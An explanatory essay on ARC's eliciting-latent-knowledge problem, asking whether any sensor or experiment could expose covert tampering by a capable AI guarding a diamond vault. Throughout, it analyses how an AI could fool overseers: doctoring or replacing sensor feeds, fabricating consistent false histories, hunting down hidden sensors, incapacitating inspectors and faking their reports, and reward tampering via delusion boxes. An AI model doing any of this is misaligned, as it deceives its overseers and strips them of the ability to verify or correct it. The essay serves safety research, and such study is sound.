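# Whether any sensor or experiment could reveal tampering by a very capable AI

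## The question and the setting it comes from

In AI safety, an AI tampers when its actions make observations look good to its overseers while the thing they care about has gone wrong. The overseers are the people who judge the AI's actions from sensor readings and reports. Tampering is covert when they do not notice it from what they can observe. For example, they may notice a doctored camera feed if it has a visible glitch, but not if it is flawless.

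The natural remedy is to check in another way, such as by adding a second camera, weighing the object, or opening the box. Paul Christiano argued in 2022 that this can fail against a very capable AI, in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group he founded. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a trained model to report things it knows about the world that its predicted observations do not show. The problem and most of the vocabulary come from a longer report from December 2021, and the argument about sensors is hard to follow without it.

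### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets the problem in the SmartVault, an imaginary building that holds a diamond and is full of sensors and actuators. An actuator is anything that acts on the world, such as a motor, a robot arm or a human hand. The owners can watch the room through a camera, but they do not know how to work the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so they build an AI to operate them.

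The core of this AI is a predictor. It takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate such forecasts, and another model learns to predict their ratings. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and runs the one whose forecast has the highest predicted rating.

People can follow some of these sequences step by step, but many are far too complicated, so people have to judge the plan by its forecast. Write $a$ for a plan, $v(a)$ for the forecast video and $R$ for the rating. The search looks for the plan with the highest $R(v(a))$, so two plans with the same forecast get the same score, whatever they do to the diamond. Suppose that plan A traps the thief, while plan B lets him tape a photograph of the diamond over the lens and walk off with the real one. This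 version of the story comes from the newsletter Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022). Both forecasts end with a diamond on a pedestal, so $R$ can't distinguish between them. Plan B may even score higher, because a photograph looks right every time and a real defence sometimes fails.

None of this requires malice or a mistake by the predictor. The predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond after the thief has gone. It could hardly do so unless its computation represented the photograph on the lens, and this representation is the latent knowledge. Christiano and colleagues propose to extract this knowledge by attaching a second output, a "reporter", to the predictor's internal computation and training the reporter to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The training questions come from easy cases in which people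 can be confident of the answer, such as runs where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious.

However, two very different reporters can get a perfect score on those cases. The direct translator translates the predictor's representation of the room into human terms, so when asked about plan B it answers that the diamond is gone. The human simulator uses the forecast video and the action sequence to work out what a person would believe on seeing them, and gives that as its answer. For plan B, it answers that the diamond is there. In the easy cases the person is right, so the two reporters agree and the data favour neither. If the people who label the data make a mistake, the data favour the human simulator, since it reproduces the mistake. Adding a human simulator to the vault leaves the original problem unsolved, because the search still gives top marks to any plan that would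 fool a person.

The owners could make the person harder to fool by installing many cameras that watch each other, so that an AI would have to corrupt all of them at once, or by telling the raters to pay closer attention. Christiano and colleagues consider this early on and think such care is sensible, but they give two reasons for not relying on it. It may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated system with complex plans, and where it does work, that is at best an "empirical contingency", a fact about one system and one set of sensors that nobody can count on next time. They also dislike leaving the owners in an unstable position, where they must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it while that powerful system searches for plans that fool them and holds back what it knows.

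Evidence could bear on the worry about breakdown, but it could do little to affect the worry about instability, which would remain even if every sensor so far had worked. Readers who think banks and auditors have always lived with this sort of arms race may find the worry about instability unpersuasive. Astral Codex Ten says more bluntly that giving the raters a 3D model of the room, or hiring a good security engineer, is too boring for ARC's purposes, and that the reader should simply assume a world in which people can never be sure their information channels are sound. This stipulation makes the puzzle cleaner, but it cannot be used to show that extra sensors would fail, because it already assumes they would.

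Someone could also walk into the vault and look. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues count that person as one more sensor. The visitor sees the pedestal and writes a report, the overseers read the report, and something can go wrong at each step. The case that worries them most is one in which the vault, probably acting together with other AI systems, incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself. A sensor in this usage is anything that carries information about the world to the overseer. The definition needs to be this broad because an argument about cameras alone would not cover the most natural check, which is looking in person. It also means that a claim that no sensor would help has to hold for human senses and simple instruments such as kitchen scales. An experiment here is an action followed by an observation of its result, so it needs a working actuator as well as a working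 sensor.

The diamond stands in for people's safety, which the authors discuss in terms of causal history, the chain of events that explains why an observation looks as it does. Suppose the cameras show healthy people going about their lives. The ordinary explanation is that the scene is real. But the data may not come from the camera at all, the camera may be facing a moving picture, or the figures may be automata or real people trained to look happy. A second camera at another angle would probably expose the moving picture but would help much less with the automata. How much a new sensor adds depends on where in the chain the AI has interfered, which is one reason it is hard to say in general how much more sensors would help.

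### Arguing from the worst case

ARC's method is a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and a breaker, who describes how it could fail. In the round described above, the builder proposes training on easy questions. The breaker then supplies a test case in which the predictor and the people both reason with networks of variables linked by probabilities (Bayes nets), but with different networks. The builder says the reporter should translate from one network to the other. The breaker answers with a bad reporter that training could produce instead, the human simulator. The builder may then ask for details, and wins the round by showing that the scenario contradicts itself or that training would have produced the good reporter. Otherwise the builder needs a new proposal.

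A builder cannot defend a proposal by arguing that the failure scenario is improbable, because one coherent case of failure is enough to reject the proposal. In an earlier post, *My research methodology*, Christiano describes the aim as finding algorithms for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment, by which he means an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. The story need not be likely, since Christiano and colleagues say they are open to weird counterexamples that seem plausible but unlikely.

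The breaker's counterexamples must also meet certain conditions. The model must understand the question, its answer must be unambiguously wrong, and it must in some sense know better. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and takes the original is a fair test, but someone replacing the diamond's atoms one by one over many years is not, because the right answer is no longer obvious.

The main reason Christiano and colleagues give for this standard is the fear that a method will work on AI of roughly human ability and stop working soon afterwards. Any method that depends on AI being unable to outsmart people could fail in this way, perhaps quickly and without clear warning, and experiments on weaker systems might not reveal the problem in advance. The standard also has practical advantages, because a researcher can test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment,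 and simple imaginary cases are easier to think about than messy real models. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution to ELK is possible at perhaps 50%.

The paper reports that many machine-learning researchers distrust theoretical work of this kind because it lacks good feedback and its connection to real risks is too tenuous. It shares many of these concerns, but argues that the game supplies its own feedback, since an idea counts as a failure if someone tries to make it precise and cannot. That seems a fair answer to the worry about rigour, but it doesn't address the worry about relevance. A proposal that would fail in half of all realistic situations gets the same verdict as one that would fail in one in a billion. That verdict is fine for a theorist looking for a method that never breaks, but close to useless for an engineer deciding whether a second camera is worth its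 cost.

ARC's practice was a little more graded than its rule. Early in 2022 it invited proposals for solving ELK, and its *ELK prize results* records 197 submissions and 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. A proposal earned a prize if ARC thought it dealt with all the counterexamples published so far. ARC could still describe ways for the winning ideas to fail, but for several of them it had to add a further pessimistic assumption about the world. Counting the assumptions a failure needs gives a rough idea of how robust a proposal is, but doesn't give a probability.

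### The hope under test, and three ways to read the question

Some readers of the 2021 report thought that it had given up on sensors too soon. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists awards to four people for ideas they had already put forward: David Dalrymple, Ramana Kumar, John Maxwell and Yonadav Shavit. Christiano's 2022 post answers proposals from the first three and from Rohin Shah, which he restates in his own words. The hope behind them that matters here is that if an AI tampers with one sensor, people could deploy other sensors or run experiments, perhaps with another AI's help, and notice that something is wrong. It comes in three versions:

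- People install a second set of sensors that they never ask the model to predict, and show the readings to the human who answers the training questions.
- People place sensors at random and train a model to forecast the reading of any sensor from its description, so that they can also consult sensors that nobody has built.
- People ask another AI, after the event, to design an experiment that would expose their mistake, for example by walking them through the construction of an X-ray machine that shows the room to be empty.

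(The post also discusses a separate hope, that covert tampering resembles visible tampering closely enough for people to recognise the one from the other.)

In the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano claims only that the failures are possible. He grants that the hopes may hold in practice, and he doubts that anyone expected the proposals to survive every counterexample. He says that estimating how probable the failures are would be interesting but is "definitely not what I'm doing here". The post is therefore not evidence that extra sensors *will* fail.

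Even the modest claim needs unpacking, because "no sensor or experiment would reveal the tampering" can mean at least three things.

1. **Existence.** No revealing test exists even in principle. The AI has left the world in a state in which every test gives the result that it would have given had all been well.
2. **Discovery.** A revealing test exists, but people would not find it among all the tests they might try.
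3. **Interference.** People build a test that would have worked, and the AI finds it and alters it.

Each claim calls for a different reply. A single test that comes out differently in a robbed vault and an unrobbed one refutes the existence claim for that kind of robbery. It does not refute the discovery claim, which already concedes that such a test exists. A better way of searching would help there, as would an AI adviser that people had reason to trust. To counter interference, people need a sensor that the AI cannot detect or cannot reach. If an AI destroyed the evidence and then shut down, the existence claim might still be true years later, but interference with a sensor installed tomorrow requires an AI, or some device it left behind, that is still active then.

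Christiano's text contains all three, though he does not separate them or press them equally. He asserts the existence claim outright for some kinds of tampering, saying that "no possible sensors would reveal what had happened". His example is a swarm of tiny machines that replaces the objects in the room with lookalikes. He then turns to interference, writing that "more realistically" the AI could search for sensors and tamper with any it finds. This is about as close as the Alignment Research Center post comes to ranking its sensor scenarios by likelihood, and it implies only that interference is more likely than the swarm, not that it is likely. Still, the ranking seems right, because human burglars already look for cameras and disable them, and an AI could do the same without any new physics.

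Discovery gets the least attention. Christiano touches on it when he considers limiting experiments to actions simple enough for a human to understand. He finds it unclear whether any such experiment would identify the problem, since a human experimenter would be up against "a very powerful manipulator". He words his doubt as one about whether a revealing experiment exists, but his reason is a mismatch of skill. That mismatch is a reason to think that people would miss a revealing experiment, or that the AI would lead them away from it, but only a weak reason to think that none exists. The two claims overlap somewhat here, because allowing only simple actions also leaves fewer experiments that might reveal the problem.

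Christiano notes that the tiny machines in the most extreme of these scenarios are a problem only if the overseer literally cannot notice anything suspicious about the actions that build them. The rules of the game let him assume this until a builder shows that it is impossible. Outside the game, the assumption needs its own support, and it needs more support the more elaborate the deception is, because an AI that has to build a swarm of machines has far more to hide beforehand than one that only has to edit a video feed.

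## How every sensor could be fooled

### Where a reading can go wrong

A reading reaches the overseer in several steps, and an AI could interfere at any of them. For footage of healthy people, Christiano and colleagues list six such points, which are the four already described plus failed photodetectors and altered neurons. The table pairs each one with sensors that would and would not help. The pairings are based on ordinary facts about cameras and bodies and do not come from Christiano and colleagues.

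| What has gone wrong | A check that would probably expose it | A check that would not |
|---|---|---|
| The data do not come from the camera | A camera with its own recorder and its own cable | A second camera on the same network |
| The camera's photodetectors have failed | Any other working camera | A test that the video file arrived intact |
| The camera faces a moving picture | A camera at another angle, or a rangefinder | A spare camera in the same spot |
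| The figures are automata | An X-ray or a blood test | More ordinary cameras, at any angle |
| The figures are actors | Fingerprints or DNA | An X-ray or a blood test, since actors are people |
| Tiny computers control some of the original people's neurons | A brain scan fine enough to pick out the devices | Fingerprints, DNA or a conversation |

Each step down the table leaves more of the scene genuine, so the scene passes more of the ordinary tests. To detect tampering near the top, the overseers need a sensor that shares no equipment with the one they doubt. Tampering near the bottom requires a different kind of sensor, and they won't know which kind unless they know where the AI has interfered.

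Even a sensor of the right kind may not be good enough. In its write-up of the prize entries, the Alignment Research Center imagines a robber who puts up a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the room with the diamond in it. He takes one second on his first attempt and halves the time on each later one. On the tenth, he puts the screen up in about two milliseconds, between two frames, and the camera misses it. A camera that takes 1,000 frames a second would catch him, but a robber four times as fast would beat it.

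False data can also go undetected when sensors are checked against each other. *Is ELK enough?*, a post based on joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, describes a plan that feeds every sensor the data it would have received if the AI had done nothing. The readings from the cameras, microphones and seismographs then all agree, because they describe a single consistent history that didn't happen. Only a sensor outside the feed would give a conflicting reading. The post argues that, for some reasonable predictor designs, even the direct translator would then report that the diamond is in the vault, wherever it really is.

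Christiano and colleagues add that every item on their list takes extra work. A screen could show almost anything, so someone has to deliberately make it show people living normally. Overseers can therefore also look for that work.

### The tiny-machines argument

The most ambitious deception in the Alignment Research Center post is the army of tiny machines, which leaves the sensors alone and replaces the objects. If somebody breaks one of the fake eggs, the machines imitate the sound of the shell cracking and quickly produce a yolk. Christiano gives this as an example and does not spell out the argument, but it seems to need four premises:

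1. A sensor registers only an object's effects, such as the light it reflects or its weight on a scale.
2. The machines can produce those effects whenever a test calls for them.
3. They can do this even for tests that nobody told the AI about.
4. The overseers noticed nothing suspicious while the AI was building the machines.

If all four hold, the overseers never get a reading that tells them the egg is gone.

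The claim that sensors register only effects is hard to dispute, since seeing, touching and weighing all work that way. But those effects may still be hard to produce without the object. For example, a hen's egg weighs about 60 grams, so a fake that gives the same reading on a scale needs either about 60 grams of matter in it or something hidden that pulls on the pan.

It is much less clear whether machines could produce the effects on demand. Christiano gives no figures for what the faking would require, so the rough estimates here are not his. Living cells use roughly a kilojoule to assemble a gram of protein, and egg yolk is about one-sixth protein. If machines used that much energy per gram to assemble the yolk's protein at the moment the shell cracked, the heat released would warm the yolk by around 50°C, which anyone could feel with a finger. The machines would have to be about fifty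 times more efficient to keep the change below one degree.

The machines could also make the yolk slowly the day before and keep it in the shell while the heat leaked away. That seems a much better plan, but the fake egg would then contain a yolk, and the more the machines prepared in advance, the closer the fake would come to being an egg.

Tests that come without warning are even harder to fool, because the machines have so little time to respond. X-rays cross an object the size of an egg in less than a fifth of a billionth of a second, and no machine could rearrange the contents between the flash and the formation of the image. Either the density would already have to be right everywhere, or the machines would have to detect someone bringing in the X-ray equipment, which might give them several minutes. A person cracking an egg by hand gives them a sizable fraction of a second to respond.

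Christiano's wording allows for such limits. Although he claims that no sensor would reveal some kinds of tampering, he says only that the machines could reproduce the results of "almost any experiment we perform". If even one experiment is an exception, some test would reveal the tampering, though people may not find it. The breaker in ARC's game can assume better machines, but in practice, the physics suggests looking for exceptions in fast, unannounced tests that measure several properties together.

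### Fixed fakes, replicas and machines that respond

How much a further test could reveal depends on what the AI has put in the object's place.

An ordinary fake has fixed properties, and some of them differ from those of the real object. Jewellers test stones with a probe that measures how quickly they carry heat away. Cubic zirconia fails this test, but moissanite, a form of silicon carbide, conducts heat nearly as well as diamond and usually passes. Moissanite weighs over 8% less than a diamond of the same size, however, so a good scale and a careful measurement of volume would expose it. A test therefore exists for fakes of this sort, but an owner who relied on the heat probe would still lose the diamond.

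No test of an object itself can distinguish it from an atom-for-atom copy, because the two differ only in their causal history. Christiano and colleagues think this difference can matter. In one of their examples, somebody removes a chair at 7:05 and replaces it with one chosen to look identical. They hold that it would be unambiguously wrong to say that this is the same chair and that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. That answer would be just as wrong if the person had swapped the chair one tiny piece at a time between 7:05 and 7:06.

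They make a similar point about an AI that creates a strawberry from scratch. Whether the result counts as a strawberry may have no clear answer, but people can ask where it came from. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to a plant that was alive before the AI did anything strange. The AI's strawberry has no such ancestry.

An object's causal history usually leaves traces elsewhere, though. A camera may have filmed the corridor at 7:05, and the old chair must have gone somewhere. A thief who leaves a perfect replica of the diamond still has the original. No sensor aimed at the replica would help, but showing that no sensor anywhere would help requires a further argument, because the AI would also have to conceal every trace outside the room.

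One reader of Christiano's post asked whether a tampered result is even worse than a genuine one if people can never tell the difference and their own sanity is intact. Christiano largely agreed and said this is why ARC is content with a narrow version of ELK. But he added that overseers still have to make sure there are happy people deliberating about the future, and not just cameras showing such people. I think this is right only if we distinguish between diamonds and people, which the exchange does only implicitly. Someone whose diamond is swapped for a perfect replica has lost very little, but a person whom an AI has replaced with a replica has lost everything.

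The tiny machines always differ physically from an egg, but they change in response to each test. Christiano and colleagues describe a small version of this, in which an intruder has hollowed out part of the brain of a man called Bob. When somebody asks Bob for the capital of France, a tiny machine in the gap works out the answer and makes his neurons produce the answer "Paris". An ordinary Bob who had learned it at school would give the same answer.

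The advantage of responding can be put in symbols. Let $t$ stand for a test and $s$ for a physical state of the fake. A fixed fake needs a single state that gives the right result on every test:

$$\exists s\ \forall t:\ s \text{ passes } t$$

Machines that respond need only some suitable state for each test, provided that they can reach it in time:

$$\forall t\ \exists s:\ s \text{ passes } t$$

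The second condition is much weaker because the machines can adapt to each test as it comes, instead of needing one state that passes every test. Overseers can narrow the gap by running several tests at once, or by choosing the test at random at the last moment, so that the machines have less time to change. If the tests were fast and varied enough, the machines would need a single state that passed them all, and would be close to a replica. So even if there is a physical difference, whether people find it depends on whether they can test faster than the machines can change.

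### Building the machines unnoticed

All of this assumes that the AI has already built its machines without anyone noticing. The Alignment Research Center lists this in its contest rules separately from a second assumption, that nothing done after the tampering would reveal it. Entrants had to cope with both assumptions, or show that they were impossible or inconsistent with each other.

One ARC prize winner could not think of a case in which a tiny sensor somewhere would fail to detect the army of machines before they were all active and had consumed the sensor. This is a good objection, because a half-built army can't yet fake everything in the room.

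How long the overseers have to detect the machines before they are finished depends on how the machines are produced. Suppose, for illustration, that the machines copy themselves and double in number every hour, and that ordinary sensors can detect them once they reach 1% of their final mass. About seven doublings would remain, so the overseers would have about seven hours to detect the unfinished machines with ordinary sensors. To detect them earlier, they would need microscopic instruments in the right place. The overseers would have longer if the machines copied themselves more slowly, and might have no time at all if the machines arrived ready-made from elsewhere.

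The overseers could also refuse to run any plan that they cannot follow, which would rule out most ways of building such an army in front of them. Christiano and colleagues grant that people could avoid the risk by not building systems that choose incomprehensible plans. But they worry that such systems may work very well, which would give somebody a strong incentive to build one. The assumption that nobody notices therefore depends partly on people agreeing to run plans they do not understand.

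### Finding sensors and altering them

An AI that alters the sensors avoids most of these difficulties. It doesn't have to supply a yolk or match the weight and density of a diamond, because a doctored camera will show an untouched diamond through any number of tests. It does have to find each sensor, get access to it, and know what it would show if there had been no tampering. The work therefore grows with the number of sensors, not with the quality of the fake object, which is another reason to think this case is more likely than the tiny machines.

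This is also a problem for the proposal to predict the readings of sensors that nobody has built. Suppose people ask the trained model what an infrared camera on the north wall would have shown during the robbery, when no camera was there. They want to know about the infrared light that reached the wall. But if the camera had been there, the AI would have found it and made it show an undisturbed room, so "an undisturbed room" is a true answer to their question.

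Training could push the model to report altered readings. The training data consist of readings from real sensors, so whenever the AI altered a reading, the altered value was the target. A model that reported the actual light would be penalized. Christiano says it may be "correct" (his quotation marks) for the model to report the altered value.

He also describes another way the forecast could go wrong. The model may have learned that no camera hangs on the north wall. It could then treat the typed description as a sign that something odd has happened to the dataset, and base its forecast on that. To give the answer people want, it would have to reason as if the camera were there, which no training example had required.

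John Maxwell, who proposed forecasting hypothetical sensors, replied with two suggestions. The first was to ask the model what image would form if light passing through a pinhole at given coordinates fell on a plane at other given coordinates. Tampering with a camera doesn't change the answer. The second was to train the model on spliced recordings. People could have a robot arm disable a microphone, replace it, and record footsteps with the new one. They would then join the two recordings and train the model to forecast the whole. A model that forecast silence after the tampering would do badly.

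Christiano answered that the model might just learn to predict the output of whatever procedure people had used to produce the data. In his view, training a system to say what an ideal sensor would show runs into the same problem as training it to say what is going on. The pinhole question is clearly better than the camera question, because it is the right thing to ask. But people can check the answers only in cases they understand, such as tampering they staged themselves, and a human simulator also does well in those cases.

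### Hiding sensors and adding more

Real sensors may work better if the AI doesn't know about them. Maxwell proposed a second sensor, on a closed circuit, that the AI's model of the vault doesn't include. He argued that a policy learned only from data that predates the sensor would be unlikely to account for it, and that people could also leave records of their own past actions out of the data. Christiano worries that the AI may notice the sensor, or use what it knows about people's past actions to infer where they would have put one.

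Maxwell's objection is strong against a system that repeats habits formed on old data, but weaker against one that plans by reasoning about people. Such a system doesn't need an example of this particular microphone to suspect that a diamond's owners have hidden one. Christiano also doubts that people could remove the relevant knowledge without damaging the system, since a model that knows a lot about human civilisation will know that microphones are possible.

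Even so, an AI could know that people hide microphones without knowing where a particular one is. Christiano says that the AI doesn't have to know exactly which sensors exist, since when in doubt it can predict what a sensor would show and imagine a human seeing that. This works for a human simulator, which only has to guess what people would believe, but it works less well for physical tampering, because the AI has to reach the actual device. If it had an independent 90% chance of finding each of 20 hidden sensors, it would find all of them only about 12% of the time.

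The chances would probably not be independent, however. The same person may have hidden all 20 sensors, bought them from one supplier and connected them to one computer, so the AI could find them all with a single inference. Maxwell himself noted that the risk of discovery also grows if developers keep looking at the hidden sensor while they adjust the AI, much as a test set becomes less useful once researchers have tuned a model to it.

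In the discussion with Christiano about harmless tampering, a reader made a more hopeful suggestion: if the AI has not corrupted the people themselves, they could keep adding sensors until fooling every sensor was hardly different from being honest. This seems broadly right for fake objects. Each new kind of test further limits what a faker can do, and an egg that passes enough tests has a shell, a yolk and the right weight.

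Adding sensors does not help if the AI controls the link between the sensors and the overseers, because it can falsify a hundred readings about as easily as one. More sensors help only if some of their readings reach people by a route that the AI cannot alter. If people have to do something to get those readings, the sensors help only if the AI has also left the actuators alone.

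## Why running an experiment may not help

An experiment improves on a sensor because the overseers choose what happens before they look, so a faker has to respond to what they do. For example, a looped recording of a quiet room can fool somebody who only watches it, but they would expose the loop by walking in and holding a randomly drawn playing card in front of the camera.

Overseers can also design an experiment after the event, once they know what they doubt. In the Alignment Research Center post, for example, another AI explains how to build an X-ray machine, and the picture shows the owner that the room is empty.

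The owner still has to carry out some actions and observe the result, and Christiano describes a way for each half to fail:

- The AI has tampered with the sensors that record the result, and no sequence of actions would repair them.
- The AI has tampered with the actuators. The owner may see something quite different from the proposed experiment, or the AI may have incapacitated the owner.

The condition about repair makes the sensor failure much harder to bring about than disabling one camera. An owner who distrusts one X-ray machine can buy another, develop the film at home, or cut a hole in the wall. The AI must have blocked all of these options, and any others the owner might try, to make every experiment useless.

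Tampered actuators can mislead people even when every sensor works correctly. Suppose a robot takes the X-ray machine to the vault, and the AI controls where the robot goes. The AI could send it to a copy of the vault that contains a real diamond, and the X-ray would be an accurate picture of the wrong room. If the AI incapacitates the person who runs the experiment, it usually has to tamper with a sensor too, in order to fake the report.

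### The delusion box

Christiano's model for sensors beyond repair is the delusion box, which Ring and Orseau defined in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* in 2011. They divide the world outside an agent into an inner environment and a box through which all of the agent's observations pass:

$$o = d(a, o_e)$$

$o_e$ is the true observation, $a$ is the action, $d$ is the function that rewrites the observation, and $o$ is the observation the agent receives. At first $d$ changes nothing, but the agent can reprogram it because the code for $d$ is part of the agent's action. The inner environment has no access to that code.

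Ring and Orseau's agent deceives itself, since it both writes $d$ and receives $o$. In the vault, the AI writes $d$, while the overseers choose $a$ and receive $o$. Ring and Orseau also assume that their agent has explored enough to think the box probably exists, but the overseers may have no idea that anything stands between them and the room.

The function has to depend on $a$ because of cases like the playing card. A filter that ignored the overseers' actions could replay a recording, but it could not add the right card. A perfect filter would make every result of every experiment equally likely whether the diamond was there or not:

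$$P(o \mid a, \text{gone}) = P(o \mid a, \text{present}) \quad \text{for all } a \text{ and } o$$

To manage this, the AI must work out, for whatever the overseers decide to do, what they would have seen in an untouched vault.

Suppose the overseers think there is a 1% chance that the vault is empty, which is odds of 1 to 99. After a test, they should multiply these odds by the probability of getting that result if the vault is empty, divided by the probability of getting it if the diamond is there. With a perfect filter, the two probabilities are always equal, so the overseers should still think there is a 1% chance that the vault is empty after one X-ray or a thousand.

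A real filter would probably make mistakes. Suppose that the vault is empty and that each of 50 independent tests has a 2% chance of slipping past the filter. The chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

or about 64%. Even 50 clean results would then be worth something. If a vault with a diamond in it always gives clean results, they would reduce the overseers' 1% to a little under 0.4%.

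But this calculation depends on the tests being independent. Suppose instead that the filter has a 98% chance of handling all 50 tests and a 2% chance of failing all of them. Each test still has a 2% chance of exposing the robbery, but running all 50 doesn't raise that chance. Overseers who assumed independence would think they had a 64% chance of catching the AI when they had only a 2% chance.

A capable tamperer would push the overseers towards this second situation. Besides keeping its false readings consistent with one another, it could learn from early tests which faults later tests were likely to expose, and correct them. The 64% figure depends on the filter making mistakes at random and independently in each test, but an AI that looks for its own mistakes will leave fewer for later tests to expose.

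### When more observations do help

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a related result about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect as much numerical reward as possible. In the paper's setting, something may corrupt the rewards before the agent sees them, so the agent is in much the same position as the overseers.

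The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. A state with true reward $r$ in the first world has true reward $1 - r$ in the mirror world, where the corruption is also reversed and cancels the change. The agent therefore sees the same numbers in both worlds whatever experiments it runs, though the best states in one are the worst in the other. If every pattern of corruption is possible, the worst-case loss of even the best policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

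Everitt and colleagues also show when the agent can learn the true reward. Suppose it can observe a state's reward from several other states, some of which may distort what it sees. It can learn the true reward if every state is observable from at least one state known to be safe. It can also learn it if every state is observable from more than $2q$ states, of which at most $q$ are corrupt, because a majority vote then gives the right answer. With ten corrupt states, for example, 21 would be enough.

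They consider a limit on $q$ plausible for sensory errors, where the fault depends on where the agent is, not on what it is looking at. The limit is much less plausible when an AI seeks out vantage points to corrupt, since $q$ may then rise with every camera the overseers add. Without such a limit or a safe vantage point, the agent cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one with consistent corruption everywhere. The result also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and therefore that its actuators work.

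This suggests that one sensor overseers have good reason to trust may be more useful than 21 doubtful ones, because the AI could not defeat them by corrupting a majority of sensors. But it is hard to say how overseers could come to trust that sensor when the AI understands the vault better than they do.

### Experiments that an AI designs

If people cannot think of a revealing experiment themselves, they might train an AI to find one. In the online discussion of ELK, one reader proposed rewarding an AI for describing experiments that people understand and whose results they confidently predict, but which actually turn out very differently. Finding such an experiment would count as a sign that something had tricked the overseers. The reader doubted that any tampering could escape this method, because beliefs about the world must somehow affect what people expect to observe.

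But people are also confidently wrong about many things when no one has tampered with the vault. An AI that understood chemistry far better than they did might tell them to combine 1,000 substances. They would expect nothing to happen, but the mixture might produce proteins that copied themselves. This would be very surprising, but it would not show whether the diamond was still there. The AI would have to find an experiment whose result was surprising *because* of the tampering, and it is hard to write a rule that rewards only such experiments.

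The Alignment Research Center post adds that the experiment itself could be the tampering. An AI rewarded for exposing a robbery could propose actions that interfere with a working camera, then present the strange footage as evidence. If it could do this in any vault, an alarm would be as likely when the diamond was safe as when it was gone, so neither an alarm nor the absence of one would help the overseers tell whether the diamond was still there.

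Perhaps exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than tampering afresh, so overseers could treat a vault as suspicious if a short sequence of actions produced strange results. Christiano gives a counterexample in which an AI uses $10N + 100$ steps for tampering that takes $N$ steps to undo. If it uses 200 steps, the tampering can be exposed in ten, far fewer than the hundred or more needed to tamper afresh. But if it uses 2,100 steps, exposing the tampering takes 200. That is more than fresh tampering might take in an honest vault, so the tampered vault could look safer. The formula is invented, so the example shows only that this test can fail. To rely on the test, overseers would need to know how the number of steps needed to undo tampering grows with the number used to carry it out.

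People may learn too little even from sound experiments. Christiano and colleagues consider using AI assistants to speed up the whole process of making observations, proposing hypotheses and testing them. They worry that training a predictor may be a much more efficient way to acquire some knowledge than doing science that people can follow. For example, training an AI to explain why a protein folds as it does may take far more resources than training one that only predicts the shape. The vault's AI could then exploit a fact that the assistants had not yet taught anyone, without interfering with any experiment.

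### Using the AI's own sensors and actuators

Christiano suggests getting around tampered equipment by running the experiment with the same sensors and actuators the AI uses. Suppose the vault's AI sees through one camera and works through one robot arm. If the owners use that camera and arm to open the diamond's case, the AI cannot spoil their test without impairing its own ability to act. He then gives three reasons why this may not work.

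One reason is that the AI may no longer depend on its original equipment. If it has built new tools, set up other autonomous processes or made copies of itself, it would lose little by ruining the old camera. The owners would need to know everything the AI now acts through, which may be as hard to find out as where the diamond is.

The AI may also alter a sensor so that its output looks normal to people but still gives the AI the information it needs. Ring and Orseau model this simply with a reward-seeking agent whose observations consist of a reward and some other information. The agent can program the delusion box to replace the reward with 1, the highest possible value, and leave the other information unchanged. They compare this to human drug use, but point out that the agent can still reason and receive information from the world. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, includes a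 grid world with a tile that lets the agent alter its sensors so that every reward reads as about $10^{16}$.

Ring and Orseau also estimate when the reward-seeking agent would start to use the box. Let $P$ be its probability that the box exists and $r$ its expected reward without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least $P$, since the agent gets 1 if the box exists and at worst nothing if it does not. Leaving the box alone is worth at most $Pr + (1 - P)$, which generously assumes a perfect reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore prefers the box once

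$$P > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

and may do so earlier. If $r$ is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds, and if $r$ is 0.9, it is about 91%. An agent that is already doing well honestly needs to be more confident before it gambles on the box. But the damage to its view of the world does not enter the calculation, because it keeps that view.

Christiano's remaining reason is that an AI may want to tamper even if this reduces its ability to act. Ring and Orseau describe two agents that do roughly this. Their goal-seeking agent wants a certain sequence of observations and prefers to get it sooner, with its value halving at each step. If the agent could fake the sequence in three steps but would need ten to reach the goal honestly, it would use the box as soon as it thought the chance that the box exists was above $2^{3-10}$, or about 0.8%. Their prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its next observation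 correctly, so it makes the box produce something predictable. Both agents replace their real observations with fake ones, so they can no longer see what is happening in the world.

Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently, because its goal is to get observations that rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible. They argue that an optimal version, which chooses its actions with full knowledge of the environment, would not consistently use the box, since it has more to learn from the world than from a program it wrote itself. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds conditions, including that the box cannot produce random observations and that the agent cannot already predict the environment.

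The notation may make these results look more secure than they are. Hibbard (2011) points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the arguments about the first three agents are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau themselves present them as "statements" and "arguments". The agents are also idealised, with unlimited computing power. Still, the results are enough to show that an agent's need for its sensors depends on what it is trying to achieve.

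In Hibbard's own example, an agent sees two changing variables and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses a third, hidden one. The variables follow a regular cycle, with a 1% chance of disruption at each step. The agent could overwrite its two readings, but it would then miss the disruptions and guess less accurately, so it leaves the readings alone. Its score depends on its model of the world, not directly on what it observes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a related idea, belief-based rewards, as a way to remove the incentive to tamper.

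An agent like Hibbard's is the most favorable case for the proposed escape, because blinding itself would put it at a real disadvantage. But Hibbard notes that if the world were deterministic, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe it. Similarly, once the diamond is gone and the vault is sealed, the AI may be able to predict the empty room accurately without a camera.

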